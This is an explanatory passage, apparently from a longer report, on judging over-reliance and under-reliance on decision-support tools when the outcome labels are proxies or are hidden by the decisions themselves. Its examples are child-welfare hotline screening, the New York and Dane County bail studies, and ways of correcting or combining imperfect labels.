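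An evaluator sees only Y and D, and each combination of the two covers two regions. The worker investigated 140 children the label did not mark. Half of these decisions were right (R4) and half were wrong, but they look the same in the files. The worker also left alone 100 children the label marked, and was right about 70 of them.

A real tool also mispredicts its label, so how an evaluator judges a person's reliance depends on the prediction too. If the tool predicts 0 for a child in R6 and the worker investigates anyway, the evaluator credits the worker with rejecting bad advice, even though the child was not in danger and the advice was correct.

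### One set of decisions, two sets of labels

In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) tested how much the choice of label matters by scoring the same decisions twice. They asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to judge whether 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis, once with an AI tool and once without, at least four weeks apart. The tool was trained on labels from a public repository, and the researchers chose the X-rays so that the tool's answers matched the labels on 35 of the 50.

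A radiologist and two radiology residents then graded the images without seeing the repository's labels. They placed 23 of the 50 in a borderline grade, neither clearly healthy nor clearly diseased.

The students' accuracy against the repository's labels rose from 60.4% without the tool to 65.3% with it, a statistically significant gain. Their accuracy against the new grades, on the 27 clear images, rose from 78.4% to 80.8%. This second gain was not significant in the main analysis, but it was in a secondary test.

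Most of the change came from leaving out the borderline images. Seeing the tool's answer raised agreement with the repository's labels by 7.7 percentage points on those images and by 2.5 points on the clear ones. Students may have been learning from the tool how doubtful cases are labeled in the repository. The tool's benefit was not significant when the researchers counted all borderline images as healthy, or when they counted them all as diseased.

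Changing the labels on the clear images had a smaller effect. Students who switched after seeing the tool's answer corrected 68 mistakes and introduced 33 according to the repository's labels, compared with 61 corrected and 40 introduced according to the new grades.

However, the verdicts on reliance changed in both directions. The panel found disease in five images that the repository had labelled healthy. On three of these, the tool had also predicted disease, so 101 decisions to agree with it were reclassified from over-reliance to appropriate reliance. On the other two, the tool had predicted a healthy knee, so 51 decisions were reclassified from appropriate reliance to over-reliance.

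The results show that a conclusion about whether a tool helps can depend on which experts supplied the labels. They do not establish which set of labels is better. The three graders often disagreed before they discussed the images, and their grades were more severe overall than the repository's, so they may simply have applied a different threshold. The students also had no medical training, and the experiment used only 27 images.

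### The Oracle Test

The Oracle Test, introduced earlier with the bail example, comes from work on the Allegheny hotline. In *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening*, Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018) asked which concerns would remain if the hotline's screening tool predicted foster-care placement perfectly.

A perfect prediction of placement would remove some distortions, including a racial disparity found in a copy of the first Allegheny model. Among children with the top score of 20 whose cases the county investigated, courts placed about 50% of Black children and 30% of white children.

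Chouldechova and colleagues list four concerns that would remain. Two of them, a mismeasured outcome and an omitted payoff, also came up in the bail example. The researchers add that placement may match severe abuse or neglect better for some racial groups than for others. The other two concerns are that even a perfect prediction would not explain why a placement will happen or show whether help could prevent it.

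The tool in the 1,000-case example predicts its label correctly in every case, but it is still wrong about the real goal in 160 of them. These errors come from the label, so improving the tool's predictions of that label could not correct them.

The test helps people list problems with a label but not measure them, and passing it would not make a real tool accurate. It is also harder to apply when the decision affects the label. For example, the Allegheny tool estimates the chance of placement if the county investigates. For a family that nobody investigates, the oracle would have to know what an investigation would have led to.

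### Rejecting a prediction or rejecting its target

Suppose the hotline tool gives a child a high score and two workers override it. One doubts that a court will remove the child, because the caller said a grandmother has moved in to help. The other accepts that a placement is likely within two years but thinks the child is safe this week, which is what the worker has to decide.

The worker who mentions the grandmother doubts the prediction about what a court will do, so the placement record is relevant to that disagreement. The worker who is thinking about this week disagrees with using placement as the target, and a placement 18 months later would not show that this worker was wrong.

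Guerdan and colleagues (2022) distinguish a tool's measurement model, here the assumption that placement stands for danger, from its prediction model, which estimates the chance of placement from the case data. Current measures of over-reliance and under-reliance assess how people respond to the prediction model. These measures make sense when the tool's target matches the worker's goal and the tool is wrong about a particular case, but not when the worker objects to the measurement model.

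Better data or evidence of the tool's accuracy might persuade a worker who doubts a prediction. Neither gives the other worker, who already believes the prediction, a reason to change the decision. A different label or a clearer account of what the score is for might help in that case.

In the 1,000-case example, the tool always predicts its label correctly, so a worker who overrode it because they doubted its predictions would be wrong about the prediction all 240 times. The 140 good overrides are good only because they respond to the danger the child is in, not to the chance of placement. An override looks the same in the files whether the worker knew about the danger or distrusted the prediction, so telling the two apart requires other evidence.

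### Bad overrides of a flawed tool

An override isn't correct just because the label is flawed. The tool in the example is wrong about 160 cases, so a worker can make at most 160 correct overrides. A worker who overrode it 400 times would be wrong at least 240 times.

Suppose another worker also overrides the tool 240 times, but picks the cases at random. About 38 of the overrides would be right and 202 wrong. This worker's measured accuracy would again be 76%, but the target accuracy would be about 68%, compared with the tool's 84%. With this label, a worker with a measured accuracy of 76% could have a target accuracy anywhere from 60% to 92%. To exceed the tool's target accuracy, a worker must be right in more than half of the overrides.

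Some real overrides probably fail this standard. Chouldechova and colleagues cite decades of research in which statistical models generally predicted outcomes more accurately than experts did. But those comparisons also depend on recorded outcomes, so they are stronger evidence about predicting the record than about making good decisions.

Reviews of critical incidents in Allegheny County provide evidence that does not rely on the placement label. They found many cases in which staff had repeatedly dismissed earlier calls. Each dismissal was defensible by itself, but the full history suggested that the county should have stepped in. The tool uses such histories, which can take a worker hours to read. Because the reviews only covered cases that ended in critical incidents, they do not show how often staff dismissed similar calls and no harm followed.

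After the tool's introduction, supervisors overrode it on nearly a quarter of the calls it marked for mandatory investigation, and some did so more often than others. Unless they handled very different calls, some of that variation probably reflects their own habits.

People also reject good advice when the correct answer is less disputed. In Baltay and colleagues' experiment, students wrongly rejected the tool's answer in 11.4% of their decisions on the clear images, as judged by the new grades. That was about 15% of the correct advice they received. Participants in Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment also often rejected correct advice.

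## How can decisions be scored when they change or hide the outcome?

Suppose a hotline worker sends investigators to 20 families, and in each family a child would have come to harm without a visit. The visits prevent the harm in 15 families but not in the other five. An evaluator who judges each decision by whether harm followed would mark the 15 successful investigations as needless and count only the five unsuccessful ones as correct.

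### Scoring against the outcome without intervention

A potential outcome is the outcome a case would have under a given decision, whether or not anyone made that decision. Each family has two potential outcomes: Y\*(0) is what happens to the child if nobody investigates, and Y\*(1) is what happens if someone does.

| Families | Harm without a visit, Y\*(0) | Harm with a visit, Y\*(1) | Verdict by what happened | Verdict by Y\*(0) |
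|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Yes | No | Error | Correct |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Correct | Correct |

The evaluator mistakenly uses Y\*(1) in place of Y\*(0). The worker needed to predict Y\*(0), and by that standard all 20 investigations were right. But nobody can observe Y\*(0) for a family that received a visit.

Scoring against Y\*(0) shows whether the worker recognised danger but not whether the visit helped, so the five failed visits get the same score as the 15 successful ones. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, use both potential outcomes to divide court cases into three types. In a preventable case, the defendant offends only if released. In a risky case, the defendant offends whatever the judge decides, and in a safe case the defendant never offends. Detention achieves much less in a risky case than in a preventable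 one, but a score based only on the outcome after release treats the two alike. Telling them apart requires stronger assumptions, because no defendant is both released and detained.

### Contraction: using lenient judges to check strict ones

Courts have the selective labels problem described earlier. In *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues proposed a way around it called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. The judges must also receive similar mixes of cases, as they do when a court assigns cases roughly at random.

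Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each handle 100 such defendants, and the evaluator wants to know whether a tool could choose whom to detain better than the strict judge does.

1. The lenient judge releases 90 defendants, and 20 of them miss a court date.
2. The strict judge releases 80, and 16 of them miss a court date.
3. The evaluator ranks the lenient judge's 90 released defendants by the tool's predicted risk and removes the ten with the highest scores, as if the court had detained them.
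4. If seven of those ten missed a court date, 13 missed dates remain among the other 80 defendants, compared with 16 for the strict judge.

The evaluator doesn't have to guess any outcomes, because the lenient judge really did release all 90 people.

However, the ten defendants whom the lenient judge detained stay detained throughout. The result therefore reflects the lenient judge's choices combined with the tool's, and it doesn't show how a tool that would have released some of those ten would perform. If the lenient judge is unusually good at spotting the most dangerous defendants, part of the improvement is due to the judge. Contraction also can't test release rates above 90%, and the comparison is invalid if the strict judge handles more serious cases.

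In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used contraction in a study of bail in New York City. Their data covered about 758,000 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court, the only risk that New York law directed judges to consider. Judges released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and more than half of those released failed to appear. Stricter judges drew their extra detentions from across the range of predicted risk instead of detaining the next-riskiest defendants first.

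The study's best-known figures come from a simulation in which the model's predictions determine who is released. With the same number of people in jail, failures to appear fell by up to 24.7%. Alternatively, the court could have detained up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in failures to appear. Contraction alone can't produce these figures, because the simulation releases some defendants whom the judges detained. The researchers filled in these defendants' missing outcomes using released defendants with similar records, then examined how the gains would shrink if the detained defendants were riskier than their records indicated.

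Kleinberg and colleagues also considered whether omitted payoffs could explain the judges' choices. A judge who releases someone likely to miss a hearing might be saving jail space for someone likely to commit a violent crime. But the simulated rule also reduced every category of crime they examined, including violent crime, and could do so while reducing racial disparities in detention. Concern about crime or racial disparities is therefore a less likely explanation for the judges' choices. Judges may still have given weight to a defendant's job or children, which crime statistics don't measure.

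No judge in the study saw the model's predictions. The simulation compares judges with a rule that replaces them, so it can't show how well judges would decide with the model's help.

### A trial that hides the recommendation at random

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) tested that directly in Dane County, Wisconsin. At an arrested person's first hearing there, a judge chooses between a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court, and cash bail, which the person must pay to be released. The decision support tool, the Public Safety Assessment, uses age and criminal history to rate the risks of failing to appear and of new criminal activity from 1 to 6, and to flag a raised risk of violent crime. A formula combines these ratings with other information, such as the county's resources, to recommend a signature bond or cash bail.

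Earlier evidence on the assessment was inconsistent. In *Supporting Information for Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael and colleagues list four unpublished studies that compared courts before and after reforms that included it. Two found that the share of people judges released without cash bail rose, by 20 and 11 percentage points. A third found that failures to appear fell from 30% to 24%, while the fourth found that they eventually rose. Such reforms change several things at once, so it is hard to isolate the assessment's effect.

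The Dane County trial varied only whether the judge received the assessment. According to Imai and colleagues, court staff calculated it for every case but gave the judge a printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence, and prosecutors could not manipulate them. In both groups, the judge read a police officer's sworn account of the incident and sometimes heard about the defendant's work and family.

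Assignment ran for 30 months from the middle of 2017. The published analysis covers 1,891 people from the first 12 months, each followed for a year. Its outcomes are failure to appear in court, re-arrest for a new crime, and re-arrest for a new violent crime.

### Why the unseen base rate cancels

In this analysis, Y(0) is what a person would do on a signature bond. The judge makes a false negative by giving a signature bond to someone who is then re-arrested, and a false positive by setting cash bail for someone who would not have been re-arrested on a signature bond. The court's records show every false negative, but not which cash bail decisions were false positives. Even when people pay the bail and go home, they may behave differently than they would have on a signature bond.

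Imai and colleagues published the counts for new crime from an early version of the data.

| | Without the printout (943 cases) | With the printout (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then re-arrested | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, not re-arrested | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

Let B be the share of people who would not be re-arrested if everyone received a signature bond. Nobody knows B, but chance decided who went into which group, so it should be about the same in both. Everyone who belongs to B received either a signature bond, and appears in the middle row, or cash bail, and is a false positive. That gives:

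False positives = B − share given a signature bond and not re-arrested

The printout therefore changed false positives by (B − 53.1%) − (B − 52.4%), where B cancels to leave −0.7 percentage points. It changed false negatives by 21.3% − 22.4%, or −1.1 points. The judge's total error rate was about 1.7 points lower with the printout; the two changes add up to 1.8 because of rounding.

The trial can measure the difference between two error rates, but not either rate on its own. From these counts alone, B could be between 53.1% and 77.6%, so the judge without the printout could have been wrong in 23% to 48% of cases.

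A gap of 1.7 points could easily be due to chance. With slightly updated data, Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant change in the judge's errors, either overall or among women, men, white people or non-white people. The standard error was 3.6 points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about seven points either side of the estimate, although they describe their estimates as relatively precise. They calculate that a trial with 2,000 cases would detect a real difference of five points only 30% of the time. The result is evidence against a large benefit, but the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit or a modest harm.

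According to the case counts in a March 2024 version of the paper by Ben-Michael and colleagues, the judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases without the printout and 75.5% with it. Yet the judge gave 705 signature bonds in each group. The printout seems to have changed who received cash bail but not how many people did. An evaluator who measured only agreement would have concluded that the tool was working, although it had no detectable effect on accuracy.

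### Why the tool alone can only be bounded

The tool did not set bail for any group in the trial, but the researchers know what it recommended in every case. When the tool and the judge agree, they are both right or both wrong, so only the cases where they disagree matter for comparing them.

When the judge did not see the printout, the judge and the tool disagreed in 284 cases. In 195 of them, the tool recommended cash bail and the judge gave a signature bond. The records show whether these people were re-arrested, so an evaluator can tell whether the judge or the tool was right. In the other 89, the tool recommended a signature bond and the judge set cash bail, so nobody knows what the person would have done on a signature bond.

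Those 89 cases are 9.4% of the group. If none of the 89 people would have been re-arrested, the tool was right about all of them, which lowers its error rate by 9.4 points relative to the judge's. If all of them would have been, its error rate rises by 9.4 points relative to the judge's. The difference between the two error rates could therefore lie anywhere in a range almost 19 points wide. The cases with the printout can narrow that range, because in them the judge gave signature bonds to more of the people for whom the tool recommended one, so more of their outcomes were recorded.

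Sometimes such a range is too wide to be useful. Ben-Michael and colleagues also applied the method to Pennsylvania sentencing data. They compared the decisions of judges who had not seen a prediction tool's output with those of the tool itself, online participants who saw its prediction, and online participants who did not. Every range included zero, so they could not say whether any of the three was more accurate than the judges.

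In Dane County, the ranges showed that the tool alone would have led to significantly more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's decisions, particularly for non-white people. The difference in false negatives was generally not significant. The tool would have led to more unnecessary bail partly because it was harsher, recommending cash bail in 36% of cases, whereas the judge imposed it in 25%.

The same method can assess any rule that an analyst can apply to the recorded facts. The researchers asked Llama 3, a language model released in 2024, to choose between release and cash bail from 12 facts about each person. It would also have set unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge. Because the model is old and had very little information, this result provides little evidence about how current models would perform.

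The Dane County findings are compatible with the New York study, in which a model did much better than judges, because the two studies tested different things. The New York simulation held the number of detentions constant and tested whether a model could better choose whom to detain. In Dane County, the researchers tested the recommendations as given, including how often they called for cash bail. The tools also differ, since the Public Safety Assessment is a simple points system and the New York model learned from hundreds of thousands of cases. A better cut-off might improve the Dane County tool without changing its scores.

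### How the verdict depends on the cost of each error

An error rate treats every mistake as equally bad. To relax this, Ben-Michael and colleagues set the cost of a false negative at 1 and let w stand for the cost of a false positive:

Weighted error = false negatives + w × false positives

An unnecessary cash bail is twice as bad as a re-arrest that cash bail might have prevented if w is 2, and half as bad if w is one half.

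The weight w given to an unnecessary investigation, relative to a missed child in danger, can reverse a ranking even when every outcome is known. In the earlier example, Ana missed 40 children in danger and investigated 60 families unnecessarily, while Ben missed 100 and investigated 20 unnecessarily. Ana's weighted error is 40 + 60w and Ben's is 100 + 20w, so Ana is better if w is below 1.5 and Ben is better if it is above.

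The researchers tried values of w from 0.01 to 100. The table shows where the data clearly favoured the judge without the printout over the tool alone. The figure for new crime comes from the published paper, and the other two from an October 2024 version of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

| Outcome | Judge clearly better than the tool when w is at least |
|---|---|
| Failure to appear | 1.63 |
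| Re-arrest for a new crime | 1.78 |
| Re-arrest for a violent crime | 0.35 |

Below these values the comparison is ambiguous, and the tool was not clearly better at any value in the range. The threshold is probably lowest for violent crime because only about 5% of people were re-arrested for it, so nearly all the extra cash bail would have been unnecessary.

Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that replacing the judge with the tool would make decisions less accurate. For new crime, that conclusion depends on how the two errors are weighted. There is good evidence for preferring the judge if an unnecessary cash bail is considered nearly twice as bad as a missed re-arrest, but the result is ambiguous if the two are considered equally bad (w = 1).

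Someone whose weights favor the judge over the tool might prefer to have no cash bail at all. The researchers also compared the judge with a rule that gives everyone a signature bond, whatever the facts of the case. When w, the harm of an unnecessary cash bail relative to a missed re-arrest, was above roughly 2, the judge did better than the tool, but the rule did better than the judge. For non-white people, the judge did better than the rule only when w was 0.092 or less, meaning that a missed re-arrest is at least 11 times as bad as an unnecessary cash bail.

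Imai and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They estimated that 67% of people would appear in court whatever the judge decided, 20% would fail to appear even with a high cash bail, and only 13% would appear with some amount of cash bail but not without it. A signature bond was therefore the best choice for most people unless a failure to appear or a new crime was much worse than an unnecessarily harsh decision. These estimates assume that the researchers' data include everything that influenced both the judge and the outcome. The data leave out what the judge sometimes heard about a person's job or family, so the researchers tested how much such gaps could affect the estimates and found broadly similar results.

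A legislature or a county has to choose w, the weight given to jailing someone unnecessarily, because trial data cannot supply it. An evaluator who reports a plain error rate has set w = 1, which counts both kinds of error equally.

### Limits of the Dane County trial

The base rate, B, cancels only if the printout affects behaviour solely through the choice between a signature bond and cash bail. The judge could also order monitoring or other conditions, which the analysis leaves out. If the printout led the judge to monitor more people on signature bonds, the share who would stay out of trouble would differ between the groups, and B would no longer cancel. The Dane County Criminal Justice Council's *End of randomization on PSA used during pre trial initial appearance* (2019) reports that prosecutors and defence lawyers also received the printouts. Their arguments could have influenced those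 conditions, and a lawyer could have told a client about the score.

Ben-Michael and colleagues report that the same judge decided cases with and without the printout. This keeps differences between judges out of the comparison, but another judge might use the tool better or worse. The judge might also have learned something from the printouts and applied it to cases without one, which would make the tool's effect look smaller.

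The researchers present their results as an illustration of the method because they used only about 40% of the trial's cases. The full trial's results were much the same. The Dane County Criminal Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* reports that the full trial's researchers concluded that the assessment "failed to achieve hoped-for improvements in criminal justice outcomes", and that they identified no harmful effects.

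### When the missing outcome is also the wrong one

Contraction and random assignment deal with outcomes that are missing because of a decision, but they can't show whether the evaluator chose the right outcome. In Dane County, Y(0) records re-arrests, not crimes, and B cancels even when the label is a poor proxy. If police re-arrest some people more readily than others for the same conduct, setting cash bail for those people will look more accurate than it is, however many cases the trial includes.

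The weight w partly accounts for a defendant's liberty, which re-arrest does not measure. But it counts every unnecessary cash bail equally, whether the person pays it that afternoon or stays in jail and loses a job. A judge may have a good reason to treat those two people differently, but the score cannot reflect it.

Allegheny County could hide the hotline score at random and follow every child for two years, but it would still have to choose which outcome to count. Children in serious danger often stay out of foster care if nobody investigates, so scoring workers against whether a child would be placed without an investigation would reward them for not investigating those cases. Scoring them against whether a child would be placed after an investigation would avoid that, but it would measure how well they predict a court's decision. Either way, the county would still need other evidence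 of which children were in danger.

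## Can several imperfect labels stand in for the missing outcome?

A child-welfare agency may keep several records that bear on whether a child was in danger, such as foster-care placements, confirmed allegations of abuse, repeat referrals, families accepted for services and hospital visits. None of these is the target outcome, but they may be wrong about different children, so an evaluator might learn more from several of them than from any one.

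Combining several labels requires a measurement model, which is an assumption about how recorded data relate to the target outcome. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan and colleagues explain that developers can use this model to build a stand-in for Y\* from case data, past decisions and more than one label, and then train a tool to predict the stand-in. As with a single label, a test on held-out cases cannot reveal a flaw in the stand-in. If the stand-in leaves out neglected children, it also leaves them out in the held-out cases, so the tool's score does not fall when the tool misses them.

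Support for a measurement model therefore has to be indirect. For example, researchers can run a simulation in which they know the true outcomes and create the label errors themselves. Guerdan and colleagues warn that researchers often design such simulations around the problem their method solves, which can make the method look better than it would be in practice.

### Correcting a label with known error rates

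After Y = Y\*, the simplest measurement model is a label that is wrong at fixed, known rates. Let a be the label's false-positive rate, which is the share of cases without the target outcome that it marks anyway. Let b, which had a different meaning in the earlier formula for measured accuracy, now be the false-negative rate, the share of cases with the target outcome that it misses. Then:

Labelled rate = (1 − b) × true rate + a × (1 − true rate)

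Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, build on this equation. Rearranging it gives a correction:

True rate = (labelled rate − a) ÷ (1 − a − b)

In the earlier 1,000-case example, a is 0.1, b is 0.4 and the label marks 200 children, a rate of 0.2. The true rate is 0.1 ÷ 0.5, or 0.2, which matches the 200 children in danger. The label's total was already correct, but only because its 80 false positives happened to equal its 80 misses.

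The correction is accurate only if the error rates are accurate. An evaluator who believed a was 0.05 would estimate 273 children in danger, and one who believed it was 0.15 would estimate 111. One way to estimate a and b is to use cases where the truth isn't in doubt. If experts agree that a certain kind of case never has the target outcome, the share of those cases that the label marks is a. Cases that certainly have the outcome give b in the same way.

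An evaluator can also use the formula to correct an estimate of a person's sensitivity, which is the share of children in danger whom the person investigates. The worker in the example investigated 240 children, and the label marks 100 of them, or 41.7%. The correction raises this to 63.3%, or 152 children in danger. There are 200 children in danger in total, so the worker's estimated sensitivity is 76%. The uncorrected estimate would have been 50%, and the true sensitivity is 80%.

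The same calculation fails for the tool. The label marks all 200 children the tool flagged, so the formula gives (1 − 0.1) ÷ 0.5 = 180%, or 360 children in danger among those 200. The resulting estimate of sensitivity is 180%, while the true sensitivity is 60%.

The formula assumes that the label's error rates, both for children in danger and for those who are not, are the same whatever the person or tool decided. Among the children the worker investigated, the label missed 44% of those in danger and wrongly marked 12.5% of the others, close to the assumed 40% and 10%. Among the children the tool flagged, the label missed none of those in danger and wrongly marked all of the others, because the tool had learnt the label's errors.

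An evaluator will at least notice an impossible answer, but the formula can also give a wrong answer that looks plausible. Suppose another tool also flags 200 children, and the label marks 100 of them. The formula gives a sensitivity of 80%. If the tool has learnt some of the label's errors and only 80 of the 200 children are in danger, its true sensitivity is 40%.

### When the decision changes the error rates

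A label's error rates can also depend on the decision. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues re-analysed data from the medical cost study, treating cost as a label for medical need, and found that the label's error rates differed between patients who were in the care programme and those who were not.

| Patients | False-positive rate (a) | False-negative rate (b) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 37% | 38% |
| Not enrolled | 37% | 39% |
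| Enrolled | 64% | 13% |

A likely reason is that enrolled patients get closer medical supervision, which costs money even if they need little care.

Correcting enrolled patients' labels with the rates for all patients would never work. When b is 38%, the correction assumes that the label marks at most 62% of any group, even if everyone in it is in need. But the label marks 64% of enrolled patients who are not in need, so the corrected rate would exceed 100% whatever the patients' true condition. The rates for enrolled patients give a possible but imprecise estimate. Because 1 − a − b is only 0.23 for this group, an error of one percentage point in the labelled rate moves the estimate by more than four points.

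To handle this, the researchers train a separate model for each possible decision, such as enrolling a patient or not:

1. They take the past cases in which someone made that decision.
2. They give extra weight to the kinds of cases that seldom received it, so that the group resembles the whole population.
3. They adjust the penalty for each wrong prediction, using that decision's own a and b, so that training on the label has the same expected result as training on Y\*.

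They tested this on partly simulated data based on randomised trials in healthcare and employment. Models that corrected only for label errors, or only for the effects of decisions, were considerably less reliable than models that corrected for both.

The method assumes that every kind of case had some chance of each decision, and that nothing missing from the data influenced both the decision and the outcome. On the hotline, what a caller says could violate the second assumption. The method also assumes that the error rates are the same for everyone who received the same decision. The medical cost label probably violates this assumption, because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. The researchers note that other techniques can relax it.

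### Estimating the error rates from two labels

Sometimes an evaluator can estimate a and b without knowing Y\* for any case. Latent class analysis treats Y\* as a hidden category and infers it from the pattern of agreement among several labels. Its central assumption is that the labels' errors are independent among cases with the same Y\*. Guerdan and colleagues list it among established measurement models, along with Sui Hui and Steven Walter's related 1980 design for medical tests, which uses two tests in two populations.

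Suppose two hotline offices, North and South, each handle 1,000 referrals. The evaluator has the placement record for every child, and a doctor has separately reviewed every child's medical history for signs of serious danger.

| Marked by | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Placement record and doctor | 104 | 57 |
| Placement record only | 96 | 93 |
| Doctor only | 136 | 113 |
| Neither | 664 | 737 |

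The six unknowns are a and b for each label and the share of children in danger at each office. Each office supplies four counts, but the fourth follows from the other three and the total, so the two offices give six equations. One office alone would give three equations for five unknowns.

In North, the placement record marks 20% of children and the doctor marks 24%. If the two were unrelated, they would both mark about 4.8% of children by chance. They actually both mark 10.4%, an excess of 5.6 percentage points. Because the model assumes independent errors, only real danger can explain the excess. Let p be the share of children in danger at an office, and let J be 1 − a − b for a given label, the bottom line of the correction formula. Then:

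Excess agreement = p × (1 − p) × J for placement × J for the doctor

Comparing the offices gives the remaining equations. The placement record marks 5 points more children in North than in South, and the doctor marks 7 points more. Each rise equals that label's J multiplied by the difference in danger between the offices. Dividing the excess by the product of the two rises removes both values of J:

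North: 0.056 ÷ (0.05 × 0.07) = 16 = p(1 − p) ÷ (difference in danger)²

South: 0.0315 ÷ (0.05 × 0.07) = 9 = p(1 − p) ÷ (difference in danger)²

In the solution, 20% of children are in danger in North and 10% in South. (A second solution, 80% and 90%, would require both labels to be worse than guessing.) J for placement is then 0.05 ÷ 0.1 = 0.5, which gives a = 0.1 and b = 0.4. For the doctor, a = 0.1 and b = 0.2.

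This method fails when the labels share errors. Suppose the doctor sees the placement record and copies it. The two labels then agree on every child, marking 200 in North and 150 in South. The same equations would imply that both labels are perfect and that 15% of South's children are in danger, when the true figure is 10%. An evaluator who used the tool from the 1,000-case example as a second label would make the same mistake, because the tool always agrees with the placement record. A dentist who combined two readings of the same X-ray would make it too.

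The labels must also be equally accurate at both offices, which they wouldn't be if South's judges removed children more readily. With six equations for six unknowns, the evaluator has no spare data to test any of these assumptions. A third label would give 14 equations for eight unknowns, so a poor fit would suggest that at least one assumption was wrong. But a good fit would not prove that the hidden category is danger, because the model could also fit well if all three labels mainly reflected how closely agencies watch a family.

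### Using expert agreement as a label

Experts' past decisions are another source of information about the target outcome. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2025) uses those decisions as the label where experts tend to agree, and the recorded outcome elsewhere. If nearly every hotline worker would investigate a certain kind of call, such calls count as positive even when no placement followed. This method can also supply labels where past decisions prevented the outcome from being observed.

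Usually only one worker decides each call, so the researchers can't measure agreement by counting votes. Instead, they train a model to predict the workers' decisions and use influence functions to estimate how much each past decision contributed to a given prediction. If a confident prediction is based on many workers' decisions, others would probably have decided the same way, but if it is based on only one or two workers' decisions, it may reflect their personal habits.

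In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, models trained on both outcomes and expert decisions predicted better than models trained on either alone, in a simulated clinic and on child-welfare data. The simulation is the more direct test because the researchers knew the true outcome of each case. For the child-welfare data, they could only compare predictions with other recorded outcomes.

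Experts may also agree on a wrong answer. The method then replaces the recorded outcome with their shared mistake, even if the record was right. It assumes that experts who agree are right, and held-out data cannot test that assumption.

Allegheny's reviews of critical incidents found repeated dismissals, which suggest how this could happen on a hotline. If most workers would have dismissed those calls, the method would label them safe. A tool trained on the labels would learn to score similar calls low. A worker who noticed the pattern and sent an investigator would be marked wrong for disagreeing with colleagues. Adding more experts would not help if they all made the same mistake.

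Expert agreement is therefore riskier for scoring individual workers than for training a tool. An evaluator who uses it should at least rely on decisions made before the tool arrived, since workers who see the same score may agree because of the score. It would also help to look for harm among cases the experts agreed were safe, using records the experts did not create.

### Checking a tool against hospital injuries

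Hospital records are one such source. In a study published in *JAMA Pediatrics* in August 2020, Rhema Vaithianathan, Diana Benavides-Prado and others linked Allegheny's child-welfare records to those of the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh. The study covered 47,305 children referred between April 2010 and May 2016, before the hotline tool came into use. The researchers calculated the score each child would have received and compared the highest-scoring 5% with the lower-scoring half.

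| Reason for hospital visit | Highest-scoring 5%, per 100 children | Lower-scoring half, per 100 children |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 14.5 | 4.9 |
| Injury from abuse | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Suicide attempt or self-harm | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The tool was trained to predict placement, not injury, so these differences are evidence that its scores also reflect harm. As a placebo test, the researchers looked at hospital visits for cancer, which maltreatment should not affect, and found no association with the scores. This makes it less likely that the injury results come from faulty data linkage or from high-scoring children using the hospital more.

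Vaithianathan goes too far in *Algorithm sensitive to child injury risk*, a news release from AUT, the Auckland university where she worked, when she describes the study as "settling a longstanding debate" about removal as a proxy for harm. The study shows that the score is related to injury across thousands of children, but it could still be wrong about many of them. About 98 in 100 of the highest-scoring children had no recorded hospital visit for an abuse injury. Some of them may have been in serious danger anyway, since neglect often leaves no injury to treat. Poverty could also contribute to both placements and accidents, and the cancer test might not detect this.

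Injuries that doctors attribute to abuse are closer to the target outcome, but clinicians must decide when to record that cause. MDedge's *Clinicians More Likely to Flag Black Kids' Injuries as Abuse* describes a study of American children hospitalized with injuries between 2006 and 2016. Black children in the study were more likely than white children to receive a code for suspected abuse. If courts also remove Black children more readily, placement and hospital codes could agree partly because they share a bias. Contemporary Pediatrics (2025) reports that estimates based only on abuse codes overstated how common physical abuse was, with errors of 2.0% to 14.3%.

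According to AUT, the score was also particularly sensitive to the risk facing white children. Vaithianathan takes this to mean that the county may be under-protecting them. If white children were injured more often than Black children with the same score, the score could instead be overstating the danger to Black children. In the Obermeyer study, Black and white patients with equal scores were not equally ill, and the researchers had laboratory results to help them decide between similar explanations.

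Deaths are harder to miscode than the cause of an injury, but much rarer. In *Injury and Mortality Among Children Identified as at High Risk of Maltreatment*, Vaithianathan, Rouland and Putnam-Hornstein used injury and death as outside outcomes for a New Zealand model. They trained the model to predict confirmed maltreatment among children born in 2010, then scored children born in 2011 and flagged those with the top 10% and 20% of scores.

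Guerdan and colleagues call this kind of check outcome cross-validation, and also recommend measuring decisions against several outcomes. The outcomes should come from different sources. Confirmed allegations and placements both tend to follow an investigation, so a worker who scores well on both may simply have sent investigators to families where they were likely to find something. Even hospital injuries are a biased measure of overrides, because an investigation may prevent the injury that would have shown the investigation was needed.

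### How wrong would the label have to be?

If no other record is good enough to correct the label, an evaluator can still work out how much label error would change a conclusion. This is called sensitivity analysis (unrelated to the sensitivity of a test). Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, developed a version for re-arrest records. They assumed a number of people who reoffended without being caught, then calculated the best and worst results possible across all the ways those people could be distributed between high and low scores.

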